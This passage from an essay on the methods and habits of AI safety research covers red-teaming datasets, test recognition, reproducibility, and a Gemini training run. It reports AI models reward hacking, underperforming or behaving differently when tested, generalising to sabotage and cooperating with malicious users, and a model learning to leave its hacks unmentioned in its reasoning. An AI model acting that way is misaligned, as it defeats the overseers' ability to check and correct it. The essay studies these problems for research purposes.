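*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their work as showing a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and so risks everyone thinking alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own institutions outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths. In Bo and colleagues' survey, technical researchers worked with people from other disciplines less often than anyone else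 did, so assumptions they all share may go unquestioned.

Other researchers have asked safety specialists for their opinions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts about risk and their familiarity with safety research. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) covered possible catastrophes, promising research directions and the field's mistakes. Like most interviews with staff at frontier companies, they contain more about where people think AI is going than about how they do their jobs.

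### No agreed answer to score against

Patel could count a digit-recognition model's mistakes because every digit had a label, but a researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers first has to decide which answers are harmful. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees called this "the really hard part" and admitted that their own work had assumed somebody else had done it. Another complained that researchers invent a scale from 0 to 100, declare it the measure of goodness and all optimise for it.

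Alvarado Garcia and colleagues show that existing collections of red-teaming prompts define harm differently. HH-RLHF relies on people's judgments of which outputs are harmful. AdvBench counts violations of a model's safety constraints, and HarmBench uses a fixed list of categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm. A model could therefore improve on one collection and get worse on another without any error in the code. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field hasn't agreed on the scope of red teaming or how to assess it.

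Researchers have hardly any past cases of the most serious harms to learn from. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain" for this reason. To make them, the company relied on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and its own experts' judgment. A safety team may never learn whether its estimate was right, and it wants to prevent the harm that would test it.

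Researchers can get around part of this problem by building a model with a known fault, much as Kaur and colleagues planted errors in a dataset. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic deliberately created a version of Claude that seeks reward. A test that misses the planted fault is inadequate, but one that detects it might still miss a fault that arose by accident and looked different.

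### Models that may recognise a test

Unlike a digit reader, a capable language model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Why do models task game?* investigates why models take shortcuts that earn points without doing what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. If a model expects closer supervision in a test than in ordinary use, its test results will look better than its later behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognises evaluations and deliberately underperforms in them.

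This makes good results hard to interpret. After reading the system card for Claude 4 (Anthropic's report on testing the model), the blogger nostalgebraist asked in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* whether a deceptive model would have produced the same findings. The blogger strongly doubted that the model was dangerous, but very little of that doubt came from evidence in the card.

An invented example shows why the question matters. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding its aims. An honest model passes a certain test 99% of the time. A deceptive model that recognises the test passes 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive becomes

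0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.2%.

The researcher has learned almost nothing. If a deceptive model would pass only 20% of the time, the chance that this model is deceptive would fall to 2.2%. So how much the result tells the researcher depends on how often a deceptive model would pass, and the researcher can't measure that on a model whose honesty is in doubt.

### Training runs that outsiders cannot repeat

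Patel's students could retrain a model in minutes. Safety researchers often want to know how a long and expensive training run changed a model's behaviour, and they may have only one run to study.

*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* discusses a result that was only partly reproduced. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model on real programming tasks from the company's own systems. The model learned reward hacking, exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. It also consistently began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. In 2026, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with four open models and a public set of programming problems. Their models reliably learned to hack the scoring, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs.

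The difference could come from the models, the programming tasks or chance. To find out which, a researcher would repeat Anthropic's training several times, changing one thing at a time. Outsiders don't have the company's training environments, and even its own staff would have to justify the computing power it would take.

Safety researchers sometimes have to argue about causes they can't easily test. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) says that qualitative arguments currently dominate discussion of how reinforcement learning makes some model traits more common. It proposes a way to measure the training pressures behind these changes. If the method works on large models, researchers can check some judgments that now rest on intuition.

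Confidentiality is a separate obstacle, both for researchers and for the people who study them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues say that limited access makes it hard to observe red teaming directly. Companies do give some outsiders access. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic planned to have METR review its incidents independently, and Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI towards what it calls embedded evaluations. These outsiders come to examine models, but they may also be well placed to record how staff investigate a fault.

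### How a penalty hid shortcuts in a Gemini training run

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's full report.

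| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Balayn and colleagues found that many developers simply retrain a model and check whether the problem has shrunk. Here, that check could mislead a developer into concluding that the penalty had worked. The problem, as measured by what the model wrote, fell by 61%, but the penalty acted on the same text, so the model could have produced the same fall either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

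Suppose 100 of every 1,000 solutions were hacks at the start of training. The model would have mentioned about 89 of them in its reasoning and left about 11 unmentioned. If hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, there would be 126 at the end, 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only a tenth. The 61% fall in hacking-related words would then greatly exaggerate even the fall in mentioned hacks, perhaps because the model used fewer telltale words each time.

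The features are only signs of hacking, so the number of hacks may not have risen by exactly 26%. But the number of unmentioned hacks would still have risen unless the total had fallen by more than 69%. If the total had halved to 50, for example, about 18 hacks would have gone unmentioned, compared with 11 at the start.

In a comparable Google run, the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and hacking-related talk stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the affected run. That run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect might be larger or smaller in a full-sized run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

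To discover the problem, somebody had to look for hacks in the solutions as well as in the reasoning. That takes the same kind of suspicion as opening the forum posts when the scores are high. Researchers can also miss something because nobody has built a test for it yet. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because no benchmark for it existed yet.

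### Ordinary engineering in safety work

Despite these differences, the older studies can still teach safety researchers something, because much of safety work consists of collecting data, writing code and comparing a result with a baseline. Google's evidence about the penalty came from such a comparison. *Why do models task game?* also resembles a debugging report. It lists possible motives for a model's behaviour and then looks for experiments that would tell them apart, the step that most of Balayn and colleagues' participants skipped.

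People who build products with AI models may not separate safety from engineering. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), researchers asked developers a broad question about "AI safety", and the developers described specific technical failures in their own systems. These developers weren't frontier safety researchers, and they might have answered differently if their job had been to look for deception.

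All ten of Patel's students failed to hold out whole writers for testing, which is probably among the easiest mistakes to repeat in safety research. Suppose a team trains a detector to recognise deceptive answers. It writes 50 scenarios in which a model might lie and rewords each one 20 times, giving 1,000 prompts. If the team puts a random 90% of the prompts in the training set, practically every test prompt will be a reworded version of prompts in that set. The detector can score well by recognising the 50 scenarios and then fail on a new kind of lie. The team should instead hold out whole scenarios for testing.

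Silent bugs may be even more dangerous in safety work. Ada's mismatched comparison at least produced a suspiciously low score, but a similar bug in a test for harmful answers can make a model look safer. If the program accidentally sends empty prompts, the model will give no harmful answers and the team will see the 0% rate it hoped for. The team would find the fault in a minute by reading ten of the replies.

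The findings on over-trust in explanations probably apply to frontier safety work too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of language models, says that many researchers assume understanding these mechanisms makes models safer, but that this assumption is largely untested. It also warns that stopping a behaviour by altering part of a network is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The altered part might, for example, be one that the network needs for many other things.

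When Lincroft and colleagues asked their philosophy students what they thought of interpretability techniques, several declined to give a view or said they trusted the logit lens because of their contact with the workshop's facilitators, not because of anything in its output. Researchers developed explanation tools for years assuming they would help people, before experiments showed that the tools could make decisions worse. Bo and colleagues worry that safety researchers may likewise develop technical fixes for harms that nobody has studied in people.

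Some habits of production engineers look less useful for frontier safety work. Releasing a model gradually works when failures are frequent, visible and minor. It would probably not reveal a rare failure in time, and a single case of serious misuse could be too many. Teams that pursue only the ideas with the largest early gains are assuming that the early score measures what they care about, and the word count in Google's training run did not.

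### Guides and system cards

Outsiders have done few studies of safety research, so the most detailed descriptions come from the people who do it. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, and Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, have published advice on how to run a research project. Nanda distinguishes three stages: exploring a problem, testing an explanation of it, and writing up the result. Newcomers can learn from such guides why a researcher might run a quick, messy experiment before a careful one.

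Other guides cover a single kind of work. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) explains how to design tests for dangerous capabilities, mostly with examples from cybersecurity. Its four authors all worked at Pattern Labs, and they call the paper a practitioners' perspective. They begin with threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm and how, and then choose a test that fits the threat. For instance, a test in which an expert guides the model at every step doesn't measure whether a beginner could use the model to break into a company's network.

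These guides can fill in some of what interviews miss, because their authors have time to think and can describe technical details that an interviewer might not know to ask about. A guide can pass on what Collins calls relational knowledge, but it will leave out habits that its author doesn't recognise and an observer might notice. Authors may also describe how they think research should go, which an observer could compare with what happens in an ordinary week.

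System cards and safety reports describe the tests a company ran on a particular model. They contain far more figures than any interview, along with some reasoning. For example, Google devotes about three pages of its report on Gemini 4 Argon to the key assumptions behind its overall assessment of whether people could lose control of the model.

The company still decides what to publish. A policy manager at a nonprofit told Bo and colleagues that AI companies have a business incentive to make their models look robust, and that people believe these companies too readily because they employ the best scientists. Google's account of its accidental penalty shows that companies sometimes publish their mistakes, but readers can't tell how many they leave out. Researchers with no product to sell can also report too little. Another interviewee in Bo and colleagues' study said that descriptions of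 successful red-teaming attacks often lack the detail needed to reproduce the attacks or generalise from them.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of red teaming. Outsiders could then check more of the published claims, although companies would probably resist sharing anything that helps competitors or attackers. The code would do less to preserve judgments that researchers never wrote down. If a researcher dropped an idea after glancing at a training curve, the shared files might contain the curve, but they wouldn't include a record of what looked wrong with it.
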